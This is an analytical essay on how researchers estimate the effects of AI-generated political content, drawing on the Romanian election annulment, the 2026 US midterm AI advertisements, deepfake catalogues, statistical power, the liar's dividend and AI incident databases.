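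The third claim is that the campaign changed the result. Georgescu finished about 351,000 votes ahead of third place, so the campaign put him in the runoff only if it won him about a sixth of his 2.12 million votes, or somewhat fewer if those voters would otherwise have split between his two closest rivals. That is possible, given how quickly he rose with little television coverage. Elena Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, to second place by only 2,740 votes, so even a weak campaign could have determined who faced Georgescu by drawing slightly more votes from one of them than from the other.

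The May 2025 rerun is a rough test of the main rival explanation, that many Romanians wanted a nationalist outsider regardless of what they saw on TikTok. In November 2024, Georgescu and another nationalist, George Simion, together won about 37% of the vote. In the rerun, with Georgescu barred and the TikTok operation exposed, Simion won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. Demand for a nationalist was evidently real, but it doesn't explain why so many of those voters first chose Georgescu over the better-known Simion, and that choice is where an online campaign could have had most of its effect. Anger at the annulment may also have raised Simion's vote, which makes the two elections harder to compare.

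### What the Romanian court had to find

Romania's presidential election law includes a counterfactual test. It provides for annulment if fraud in the voting and counting could have changed who won or which candidates reached the run-off. The recount had found no such fraud, and the test does not cover what people watch on TikTok.

The court relied on its general constitutional power to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, rather than on that provision. It found that irregularities had distorted voters' free choice, equality between candidates and the transparency of campaign finance. The court had to establish that the process had been unlawful in serious ways, but it didn't have to estimate how many votes had changed, and it didn't give an estimate.

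Some of that evidence was easy to check, because a declaration of zero spending is hard to reconcile with a large and visibly paid campaign. The rest depended on intelligence reports that voters and Georgescu's lawyers could not test. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, should set out the violations and the proof precisely, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Its code on elections allows annulment where irregularities "may have affected the outcome", which is easier to show than that they did. Courts could almost never annul an election over an online campaign if they had to prove that it changed votes, but the lower standard could let them annul almost any close election.

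Process tracing works very well for one outcome in this case, the annulment. The judges upheld the result, the documents then appeared, and four days after their first ruling the judges annulled the election and gave their reasons in writing. The campaign, or at least its exposure, caused the annulment. Whether the campaign caused Georgescu's first-place finish is much less certain.

### Counting AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

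In the 2026 American midterm elections, much of the AI content came from campaigns and political groups that openly identified themselves. They bought airtime for it, so researchers could count the advertisements and estimate their cost. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published on May 28, contains the first count, which put spending on these advertisements at no less than $19.7 million. The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign.

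| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share of advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | – |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% |
| Estimate after the election | – | $187 million | 90% |

Staff at the Wesleyan Media Project looked for news reports of AI advertisements, searched for AI disclaimers, and flagged suspicious pictures in the advertisements they were already tracking. The project stresses that the resulting total is a minimum. The method also favours advertisements that journalists cover or that carry a disclaimer. Better searching may explain part of the increase since May, but it could not on its own explain a rise from $50,000 to $137 million.

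*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a sense of how much the count could miss. In a survey of political consultants, 83% said they used AI tools at work at least once a week, for tasks such as drafting scripts, cutting voiceovers and writing fundraising emails. A script that a chatbot wrote and an actor read would almost never appear in the project's list. The count in effect covers only visible uses of AI. It provides little evidence of which party relied more on uses that viewers couldn't see, though more Republican than Democratic consultants reported using AI daily.

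The $137 million total also covers very different uses of AI, from replacing stock footage of a handshake to imitating a candidate, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). A generated handshake misleads nobody about anything important, so the total is not the amount spent on deepfakes or misinformation.

The last row of the table comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which credits the figures to the journalism institute Poynter. It probably doesn't continue the same series as the rows above it. Republicans were responsible for about 178 of the 220 advertisements in October. To raise their share to 90% by election day, they would have needed about 200 more, with no new ones from anyone else. That would have nearly doubled the number of advertisements in just over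 three weeks, while spending rose by only 36%. A change in the method or in the definition of a Republican-aligned group seems more likely. In every count, Republicans and their allies made the great majority of the AI advertisements identified.

Spending is also an imprecise measure of exposure, because the same million dollars buys far more viewers in a small town than in Houston, and some viewers will have seen one advertisement thirty times. By late May, the project had identified $19.7 million of spending on AI advertisements, equal to about 1% of the almost $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races. That share was larger by the autumn, but voters still saw AI advertisements among a great many ordinary ones.

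### The Texas Senate race

The heaviest use of deepfakes against one candidate was probably in Texas, where the Democrat James Talarico ran for the Senate against Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general. One advertisement from Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. Another, from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, put him in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and had him sing about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that people viewed this second advertisement online millions of times.

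Talarico won, and McFall (2026) notes in *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms* that he was the first Democrat Texas had elected to the Senate since 1988. Democrats also won Senate races in Michigan and South Carolina and took both houses of Congress.

The election result doesn't show that the AI advertisements failed to sway voters or helped the other side, because it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of attack advertising in general. In May, strategists and experts said that such AI advertisements appeared to be effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026). After the election, the columnist Jerry Seib, quoted in Political Wire's *Do Attack Ads Work Anymore?* (2026), wrote that some of the year's negative advertisements had backfired, but he was writing about all attack advertisements, whether or not they were made with AI.

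Nor can a defeat show that the advertisements had no effect. Suppose that a candidate who relied on them lost by four points. All of these histories fit that result:

| Result without the AI advertisements | Effect of the advertisements | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by 6 | Gained 2 points | Lost by 4 |
| Lost by 4 | None | Lost by 4 |
| Lost by 2 | Cost 2 points | Lost by 4 |
| Won by 1 | Cost 5 points | Lost by 4 |

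Choosing between the rows requires an estimate of the first column, and the rival explanations affect that estimate. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and forecasters had expected a Democratic victory, though a smaller one. Michael Traugott, a political scientist quoted by McFall, blamed the candidates Donald Trump had promoted. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about AI data centres helped Democrats in important races. Gallup found that 70% of Americans, and 63% of Republicans, opposed building data centres in their area.

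Comparing races can also mislead, because campaigns often attack hardest when they are afraid of losing. If Republicans bought the most AI advertisements in the races they were increasingly likely to lose, the places with the most advertisements would show the worst Republican results even if every advertisement had won the party votes.

Attribution is harder in Texas because Talarico used the deepfakes against the people who made them. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a Talarico advertisement in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks and says he doesn't need AI because the facts about Paxton are damaging enough. A second advertisement accused Paxton of selling off Texas for data centres and carried the label "Made by humans, not AI." Each fake may have persuaded some viewers while giving Talarico a theme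 that won back more votes than the fake lost him. The effect of a single viewing would then have the opposite sign from the effect of the whole strategy. The second advertisement also links AI-generated content to data centres, so a voter who said that AI had influenced their choice might have meant the data centres.

Polling supports the idea of a backlash but doesn't establish one. In a survey that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But people also disapprove of negative advertising in general, and many still vote for the candidate who uses it. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that a fake may influence voters even if they recognize it as one. He also expects effects that a vote count wouldn't show, such as candidates spending time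 on rebuttals and voters deciding they can't believe anything.

### How researchers could test the Texas claim

Television markets offer a better comparison than wins and losses. Their borders often separate similar neighbouring counties, whose residents see different numbers of political advertisements because the rest of each market differs. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared such counties in a 2018 study of American presidential elections. They found that advertising had almost no effect on total turnout, but that a one-standard-deviation change in the balance of advertising shifted the candidates' vote shares by about half a percentage point.

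A researcher could apply the design to 2026 by combining advertising records with county results. The hardest part would be separating the effect of the AI advertisements from that of other advertisements. In the Texas Senate race alone, advertisers spent over $112 million between September 8 and September 27, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Outside groups paid for 82.5% of this, and Paxton bought almost nothing. A county that saw more deepfakes of Talarico probably also saw more conventional attacks on him, often from the same groups. Many of the fakes also spread online, where market borders don't apply.

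Even a perfect version of this study would estimate the effect of running the advertisements, not the effect of using AI to make them. Without AI, the same groups would very likely have run other advertisements, perhaps with an actor playing Talarico or with his real words beside an ominous photograph. A survey experiment could compare the crayon advertisement with versions like these, though, as with any survey experiment, researchers would need to discount the results before applying them to the electorate.

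### A catalogue of 78 cases from 2024

Researchers can collect many cases and look for patterns instead of studying one election closely. The 2024 campaigns were the first that most people expected AI to transform. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) describes how legislators and regulators hurried to prepare. By the end of that year, many observers had concluded that AI had not transformed the campaigns.

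The best-known evidence came from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, published in December 2024 by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They analyzed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they asked whether the content's makers meant to deceive and how much similar content would have cost to produce without AI.

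Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 election deepfakes they studied. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a speech or improve their own materials. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a hired video editor, photo editor or voice actor could usually have made equivalent content for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, which had found that misinformation made with simple editing, or with real pictures under false captions, was about seven times as common as AI-generated misinformation.

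Asking how much money and time a fake would have taken without AI is useful because it helps identify what AI added. But the answer is a better guide to what was possible without AI than to what would have happened. A prankster who made a fake with AI in two minutes for free might not have spent $300 and a week making it another way.

The catalogue's main weakness is that journalists recorded only what they noticed, so it over-represents fakes that were conspicuous, public and already exposed. It could not include a convincing fake that nobody detected, or a thousand AI-written comments that each looked ordinary. The share of deceptive items in the catalogue may therefore differ from the share among everything in circulation.

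The findings are also dated. Video generators have improved much since 2024, and American spending on identified AI advertisements rose more than 3,000-fold between the 2024 and 2026 elections. A realistic video of a named candidate performing a song in costume would have been expensive to fake without AI, though an obvious parody with an actor would not. Someone who repeated the exercise on the 2026 advertisements might find fewer items that could have been made cheaply without AI.

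### Rating how far an operation spread

Investigators who track covert influence campaigns need to decide quickly which ones deserve attention. In 2020 Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale in a paper for the Brookings Institution. It sorts operations into six categories:

1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its first communities, or it spreads to new communities on one platform.
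3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Analysts can apply the scale while a campaign is still running, using public traces and without a survey or control group. It also corrects the common mistake of judging an operation by how much it posted. OpenAI has used it for this purpose in its threat reports. In August 2024, the company said it had banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments about the American election and other subjects. It placed the operation at the low end of category 2, because the content appeared on several platforms but OpenAI found no sign that real people had shared it widely.

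A low rating is fairly good evidence of a small effect, since an operation with no audience fails a hoop test. It is weaker evidence for content that spreads through private chats, where analysts can't see it. Investigators also rate an operation when they find it, and it may have continued elsewhere with another company's model. OpenAI can see what an operation asked ChatGPT to write, but it has to rely on public traces to learn what happened next.

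High ratings are much harder to interpret. In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received an automated call in an AI-generated voice that resembled Joe Biden's. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned such voices in automated calls, as Tuquero recounts. Read literally, the scale would put the call in category 6 because of the ban, although Biden easily won the state's Democratic primary. The annulment would put Romania's TikTok campaign in the same category, even if the campaign had changed no votes. The Slovak recording would reach category 5 because politicians shared it, but that rating does not measure how many people believed it.

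The steps between categories also have no fixed size. A mention in a small newspaper moves an operation from category 3 to category 4, but the operation may have reached more people the day before on a popular video channel. Averaging the ratings therefore makes no sense, nor does saying that an operation in category 4 did twice as much as one in category 2.

### Rating the potential for harm

Full Fact's study takes a different approach and asks what a false claim could lead to. The 112 fact checks in it cover material seen tens of millions of times in the United Kingdom. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed each claim with a model that Peter Cunliffe-Jones had developed in earlier research. They judged that 46 of the claims had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as violence, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none, for these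 reasons:

| Why the claim had little or no potential for harm | Claims |
|---|---|
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| The subject was inconsequential | 19 |
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Those who believed it lacked the ability or the motive to act on it | 6 |

These reasons work like a series of hoop tests. A claim can't cause harm by deceiving people if nobody believes it, or if those who do have no way to act on it. The model therefore gives quite persuasive grounds for dismissing a claim that fails a test. Passing every test shows only that a claim could cause harm, not that it did.

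Judging whether people believed a claim is probably the weakest step. Without a survey, researchers usually have little evidence beyond comments and people repeating the claim. Commenters are a small and unusual part of a post's audience, and some people who repeat a claim are joking. A mistake here could move a claim from one group to the other, and this step removed more claims than any other.

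The model also counts harm that a claim could do by adding to the effect of similar claims. This is sensible for something like trust in the police, which one video will rarely change, but it makes the ratings hard to add up. If ten videos could together contribute to a single riot, all ten receive a rating for potential violence. Of the 58 potential outcomes the researchers identified, 39 could have affected a large part of society or all of it. This measures only how many people might be affected, so a slight change in the opinions of millions counts the same as a serious danger to them.

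Fact-checkers were certain that AI was used in only 33 of the study's cases, so the number of claims that were both certainly AI-made and potentially harmful could be anywhere from zero to 33. The dataset also contains only suspected AI material, so it has no comparison group of human-made falsehoods. If 41% of those were also potentially harmful, AI would not have made the average false claim more dangerous, though it might have made such claims more numerous.

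Ratings of this kind are untested predictions of potential harm, but follow-up could turn them into evidence. If researchers recorded their ratings at the time and later checked for the specific harms they had named, they could see whether the 46 claims led to more reported scams, threats or refused treatments than the 66.

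## Why the measured effects are mostly small

Most studies of the effects of misinformation have found small effects or none distinguishable from zero, although some natural experiments found larger ones. The effects may really be small, because few people see the content and many of those who do already agree with it. The studies may also have missed effects because they had too few participants, ended too soon or measured the wrong outcomes. Both explanations can be true, and an effect that is small and almost impossible to detect can still decide a close election.

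### One fake and a million voters

Suppose one million people vote in a two-candidate election, and 10% of them see a fake recording of one candidate. Of those 100,000 people, 1% switch to the opponent because of it. The candidate loses 1,000 votes and the opponent gains 1,000, so the margin moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That would change the winner only in a very close race.

To detect such an effect in an experiment, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

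n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the candidate's usual share of the vote and d is the effect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. If the candidate usually gets half the vote, the numbers are:

| Effect to detect | Size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
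| Votes lost among people who saw the fake | 1 point | 39,200 |
| Votes lost across the whole electorate | 0.1 points | 3,920,000 |

It takes a hundred times as many participants to detect an effect one-tenth the size. Detecting the shift across the electorate would require almost eight million participants, but only one million people vote.

Most studies of misinformation have far fewer than the 39,200 people per group needed to reliably detect the one-point effect. A study with 1,500 people per group has about 8% power to detect it, so more than nine in ten such studies would report no significant effect even though the fake did change votes. Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by using what they already know about the participants. If past votes and party loyalty explain 80% of the variation in how people vote, the required number falls by 80%, to about 7,800 per group.

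### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

A result is not statistically significant if its confidence interval includes zero, however far the interval extends. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI altered the results of several European elections in 2024. Stated this way, the finding puts no upper limit on the effect. It is consistent with AI having changed no votes or a few thousand that nobody could trace.

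An equivalence test does limit how large an effect could plausibly be. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether their data exclude effects that large in either direction. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen limits. The table shows four invented studies of how many percentage points a fake moved the vote, with limits of one point either way.

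| Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.0 to 4.0 | −2.5 to 3.5 | Too imprecise to say anything useful |
| 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Any effect is smaller than one point |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 | A real effect, but smaller than one point |
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | A real effect, probably larger than one point |

A news report would describe the top two studies as finding "no significant effect", but only the study in the second row gives any reason to think the fake was harmless.

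Ruling out an effect takes about as many people as finding one. If the fake had no effect, researchers would need about 43,000 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect was under one percentage point. They could use a smaller sample by setting a wider limit than one point, so the limit matters as much as the result. Social scientists often call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect, but in an evenly split vote that is ten percentage points.

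### Reasons to think the effects are small

The simplest reason is that most people see very little of this content. Budak and colleagues point out that the Russian posts that may have reached 126 million Facebook users before the 2016 election made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%.

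The people who see the most of this content also tend to have looked for it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, technology companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Budak and colleagues cite research that found no discernible change in how much fringe content Parler's users consumed, because they moved to similar sites. In the voter example, if 80,000 of the 100,000 people who saw the fake already opposed the candidate, it could turn only the other 20,000 against the candidate. It would have to change the minds of 5% of them to produce an average effect of 1% across everyone who saw it.

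Rival messages weaken the effect further. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reports that the 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, and any fake has to compete with whatever that money buys. Messages from opposing sides can also cancel out. If two campaigns each spread a fake that wins 1,000 votes from the other side, the result is the same as if neither had. Each fake still had an effect, since either one alone would have moved the margin by 2,000 votes. Cancelling out can explain why elections seldom swing visibly, but not why a well-designed experiment on one of the messages finds little effect.

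Simon and Altay's main argument is that AI makes content cheaper to produce but doesn't make it easier to get people's attention. Suppose a campaign has $100,000 and would normally spend $10,000 making advertisements and $90,000 showing them to people. If AI makes production free, the campaign can afford only 11% more views. The saving matters more to an operation that pays nothing for distribution and spends its whole budget on people who write posts, but the extra posts it could produce with AI would still need readers.

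They also doubt that better fakes persuade more people. Old photographs with false captions have long been enough for propagandists, because audiences care more about whether a story suits their views than about picture quality. People also judge content by its source, and Simon and Altay argue that a shaky phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from a stranger. This argument applies less to voice clones and fake accounts that impersonate a trusted source, as the fake Bloomberg account did with the Pentagon picture.

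Low statistical power cannot explain all the small results, because some of the experiments were very large. Simon and Altay describe one in which Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The advertisements had small but statistically detectable effects on turnout. If ordinary online political messages had large average effects on American voters, this experiment would have detected them. It provides less evidence about the effect of a shocking recording that appears two days before a vote.

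### What the studies could have missed

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a rumour leads one in 10,000 of the people who see it to join a riot. If a million people see it, 100 riot, which is enough to burn down a building. But a study of 5,000 people who saw the rumour would probably include no rioters. Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Simon and Altay cite research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

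Budak and colleagues, who are sceptical of claims about mass persuasion, agree that the greatest risk is at the extremes, and want platforms to measure exposure there. One reason is that persuasion fades, so its effects build up mainly in people who see a lot of false content. In experiments with chatbots, about 40% of the effect on attitudes remained after a month. If the effects of false posts fade at the same steady rate and simply add up, someone who sees one post a month accumulates at most about 1.7 times the effect of a single post, and someone who sees one a day accumulates about 33 times that effect. The real gap is probably smaller, since later posts on a subject are unlikely to add as much as the first.

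Short studies also miss feedback. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible cycle in which people who distrust institutions are more receptive to false claims, and the claims then deepen their distrust. A six-week experiment could capture at most one turn of that cycle. If each turn takes a year, the total effect over a decade might be much larger than the experiment suggests, but nobody has measured that total.

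Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and Western Europe, where platforms have put the most effort into moderation. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, according to Budak and colleagues. Only 13% of that time went to content from outside the United States. The company offered its services in 110 languages but had reviewers for 70. Budak and colleagues expect people in poorer and less free countries to see more false content, and think its effects there may be larger, but have little data to check this.

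Private messages are another gap in the measurements. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) note in *Misinformed about misinformation* that false claims also spread in encrypted chats, where no algorithm promotes them and researchers can seldom observe them. They consider diaspora communities especially vulnerable because governments in both their old and new countries may target them. The false claims these communities see are often mixed with accurate information, so a list of untrustworthy websites would not identify those claims.

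Finally, a study can measure the wrong outcome. Tay and colleagues give the example of a Republican who recognizes a Democrat's claim as nonsense and thinks less of Democrats as a result. A survey about belief in the claim would record no effect. Studies can also miss effects because their measures of exposure are noisy or because the effects pass through other people.

### The liar's dividend

Studies of votes and beliefs also tend to miss the liar's dividend, the benefit that politicians gain by dismissing accurate reports as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such dismissals work in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants either read a written report or watched a video about real scandals involving four politicians. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation.

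The statements used two strategies. One was to create doubt about what is true, as when Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said in 2017 that some pictures of police violence in Catalonia were fake. The other was to rally supporters against an enemy. When recordings appeared of an American mayor, Jim Fouts, making derogatory remarks about women and Black people, he called the recordings phony and accused his opponents of trying to hijack a ceremony.

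Both strategies worked against written reports. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that a false claim of misinformation cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%. Against video, the claims mostly made no significant difference, though one study found that rallying supporters could help. About 3,500 people saw the videos. Even with just two groups, the 95% interval would have extended about three points either side of the estimate, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

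Schiff and colleagues found mixed results on whether participants became less likely to believe the scandal, so the benefit did not clearly come from disbelief. They also found no general fall in trust in the media. Some supporters may have wanted only an excuse to stay loyal.

It is also unclear how much of this benefit is due to AI. Calling the story misinformation worked better than staying silent or apologizing, but Schiff and colleagues conclude only that it was at least as effective as a simple denial. Politicians could deny scandals long before deepfakes existed. If a simple denial would have worked just as well, AI added nothing to the politician's support, even though the politician escaped blame.

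The participants were also reacting to hypothetical statements in a survey, with no journalists or opponents responding to those statements. Real cases can have much larger consequences. Schiff and colleagues describe a video of Gabon's president that was meant to show he was healthy but led to accusations that it was a deepfake. The accusations helped prompt an unsuccessful military coup.

### The dispute over misinformation's harms

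Researchers disagree sharply about how to interpret these findings. Budak and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates how much false content people see, how much algorithms are to blame, and how strong the evidence is that social media causes wider problems such as polarization. Simon and Altay extend the argument to AI and describe the fear of it as one of a series of panics about new technology.

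On the other side, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) argues that misinformation is common enough to matter and affects both beliefs and behaviour. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the psychologist Sander van der Linden, a co-author of that paper, answered "Absolutely not." *Misinformation is a threat to society* (Van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2024) says that the effects are clear and measurable, and that playing them down puts fact-based public debate at risk.

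The two sides disagree less about facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that articles from fake news sites make up a small part of most people's reading and that false claims can change beliefs. Such claims can also have the clear, measurable effects that van der Linden and his co-authors describe without causing the massive social harms for which Budak and colleagues find no compelling evidence.

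The main factual disagreement is over effects on behaviour. Adams and colleagues (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, argue that nobody has established a causal link from such beliefs to harmful acts. Tay and colleagues cite a study which found that watching unreliable news reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. The study used differences in the position of television channels on American cable systems, which varies between places more or less by chance. This is good evidence of an effect on behaviour, though it concerns a whole channel rather than its false claims alone. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, lists how much misinformation affects real-world behaviour as a significant open question.

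The sides also disagree because they often imagine removing different things. Budak and colleagues ask whether protests or anti-vaccine movements would have been milder without Facebook, and note that French street protests and opposition to vaccines predate it by centuries. Tay and colleagues imagine removing misinformation itself, and argue that few people would believe the measles vaccine causes autism if the media had not publicized a fraudulent study. Both could be right, because a false claim can do harm that it would also have done without Facebook. Tay and colleagues' argument shows that the effect of all misinformation is above zero, but not how large that effect is or how much of it comes from any one source.

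In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Jennifer Allen and David Rand, two of the researchers behind the Facebook vaccine study, write that the debate over misinformation "largely hinges on definitions". Misinformation looks rare if it means invented articles from disreputable sites, and common if it includes misleading headlines in respected newspapers and false statements by politicians. Pasquetto and colleagues similarly say that Budak's team defined misinformation too narrowly, as false claims from clickbait sites. This criticism is only partly fair, because Budak and colleagues acknowledge that lists of bad sites miss false articles elsewhere, and they name politicians and the mainstream press as major sources of falsehoods.

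The broadest definition counts anything that leaves people misinformed, so misinformation has an effect by definition, and the only question left is how much misinformation there is. A broader definition also tends to reduce AI's share of the blame, because it can include politicians' speeches and newspaper headlines, which reach far more people than most deepfakes and would exist without AI.

The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove what. Budak and colleagues want evidence of causation before anyone blames social media for a social problem, because unsupported claims can distract lawmakers from other harms. Ecker and colleagues worry that policymakers will treat weak evidence of harm as permission to ignore misinformation. Equivalence tests make this dispute more manageable because both sides must state what effect size would matter. Anyone who calls the effect negligible should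 then show that the data exclude an effect that large, and anyone who calls it large should show that the data exclude small effects.

The proof needed also depends on the remedy. A label on synthetic video does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, but a ban on false political speech could do serious damage, so it needs much stronger evidence. Alarm can also do harm. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to Budak and colleagues, and both Tay's team and Simon and Altay warn that talk about misinformation can make people less satisfied with democracy.

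### Which findings still hold in 2026

Much of the sceptical case rests on how people behave, which better AI does not directly change. People have limited time, prefer sources they trust and resist messages that conflict with their loyalties. The follow-up surveys also found that the persuasive effects of chatbots fade.

Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025 that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and that they might persuade better when the evidence supported their argument. In 2026 experiments, chatbots outperformed campaign videos and elite debaters, and a model argued for conspiracy theories about as effectively as it argued against them. These results undercut most of Simon and Altay's doubts about persuasiveness, but not their point about getting attention, because the researchers paid people to take part.

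The point about attention is also weaker for chatbots than for posts, because people come to a chatbot with questions. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find and create election information, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Most of those conversations may be harmless or useful, but studies of websites and news feeds don't cover them.

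The finding that false claims of fakery rarely work against video is the most likely to be out of date. It depends on people trusting what they see, and the German newspaper readers who took a quiz on AI images in 2025 did barely better than chance. Brookings reports signs that such claims could become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. Repeating the experiment now would be a cheap way to find out.

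The effect of greater volume is harder to judge. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn that the absence of an AI catastrophe in the 2024 elections "should not be mistaken for stability." But more AI-generated posts may not mean that people see more false ones. If someone reads ten false posts a week and the number generated by AI rises from one to five, their total exposure is unchanged. Unless the AI posts are more persuasive or better targeted, about the same number of people will be misled. If AI instead raises the total from ten to fifteen, it has added to the harm. The growth of AI material in Full Fact's fact checks fits either possibility, and the large exposure studies are too old to distinguish them.

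## What incident databases and reporting laws record

Governments and companies seldom have a good study of the effects of a particular piece of AI-generated content, so they often rely on records of AI incidents, events in which an AI system allegedly led to harm. Three public databases collect such events, mostly from the news, and new laws in Europe and the United States require AI companies to report the most serious ones. Both kinds of record depend on someone noticing a specific event and linking it to AI, so they cover some harms much better than others.

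### How an event enters a database

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news articles, court filings and other public documents, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database by about May 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group happens to read.

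The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is "implicated". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an AI system as implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in substantially the same way without it. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and mostly automated monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

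1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A hazard is one that could plausibly lead to an incident.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
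4. Another model merges events that look alike.

About 1,000 AI-related events enter the OECD's screening process each day, and roughly 10 to 30 remain. The OECD does not verify the reports. Articles published more than four days after an event may create a second entry, so a fake recording could appear once when it spreads and again when a court rules on it.

The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Its curators collect cases by hand from public sources. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. The repository also records controversies, so an entry may involve no proven harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 of its cases, some with confirmed harm and others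 in which a system had only drawn criticism or a government investigation.

The AI Incident Database makes the strictest causal claim of the three because its test is based on what AI itself contributed. Applying the test to a deepfake requires knowing what the maker would have done without AI, which news reports rarely cover. The OECD's wording doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system. In practice, an entry in any of the three shows that a public source blamed AI for something. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the databases usually lack the private records needed to identify causes. For a fake video, those records would include the maker's instructions to the AI tool and the platform's logs of who saw the video.

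### Why fraud fits and a change in belief does not

If a criminal clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send $10,000, there is a victim, a date and a bank record. A death also has a date and often leads to an inquest or a lawsuit. But if trust in vaccines falls by two percentage points over three years, the decline has no single date, and nobody can report it as their own loss.

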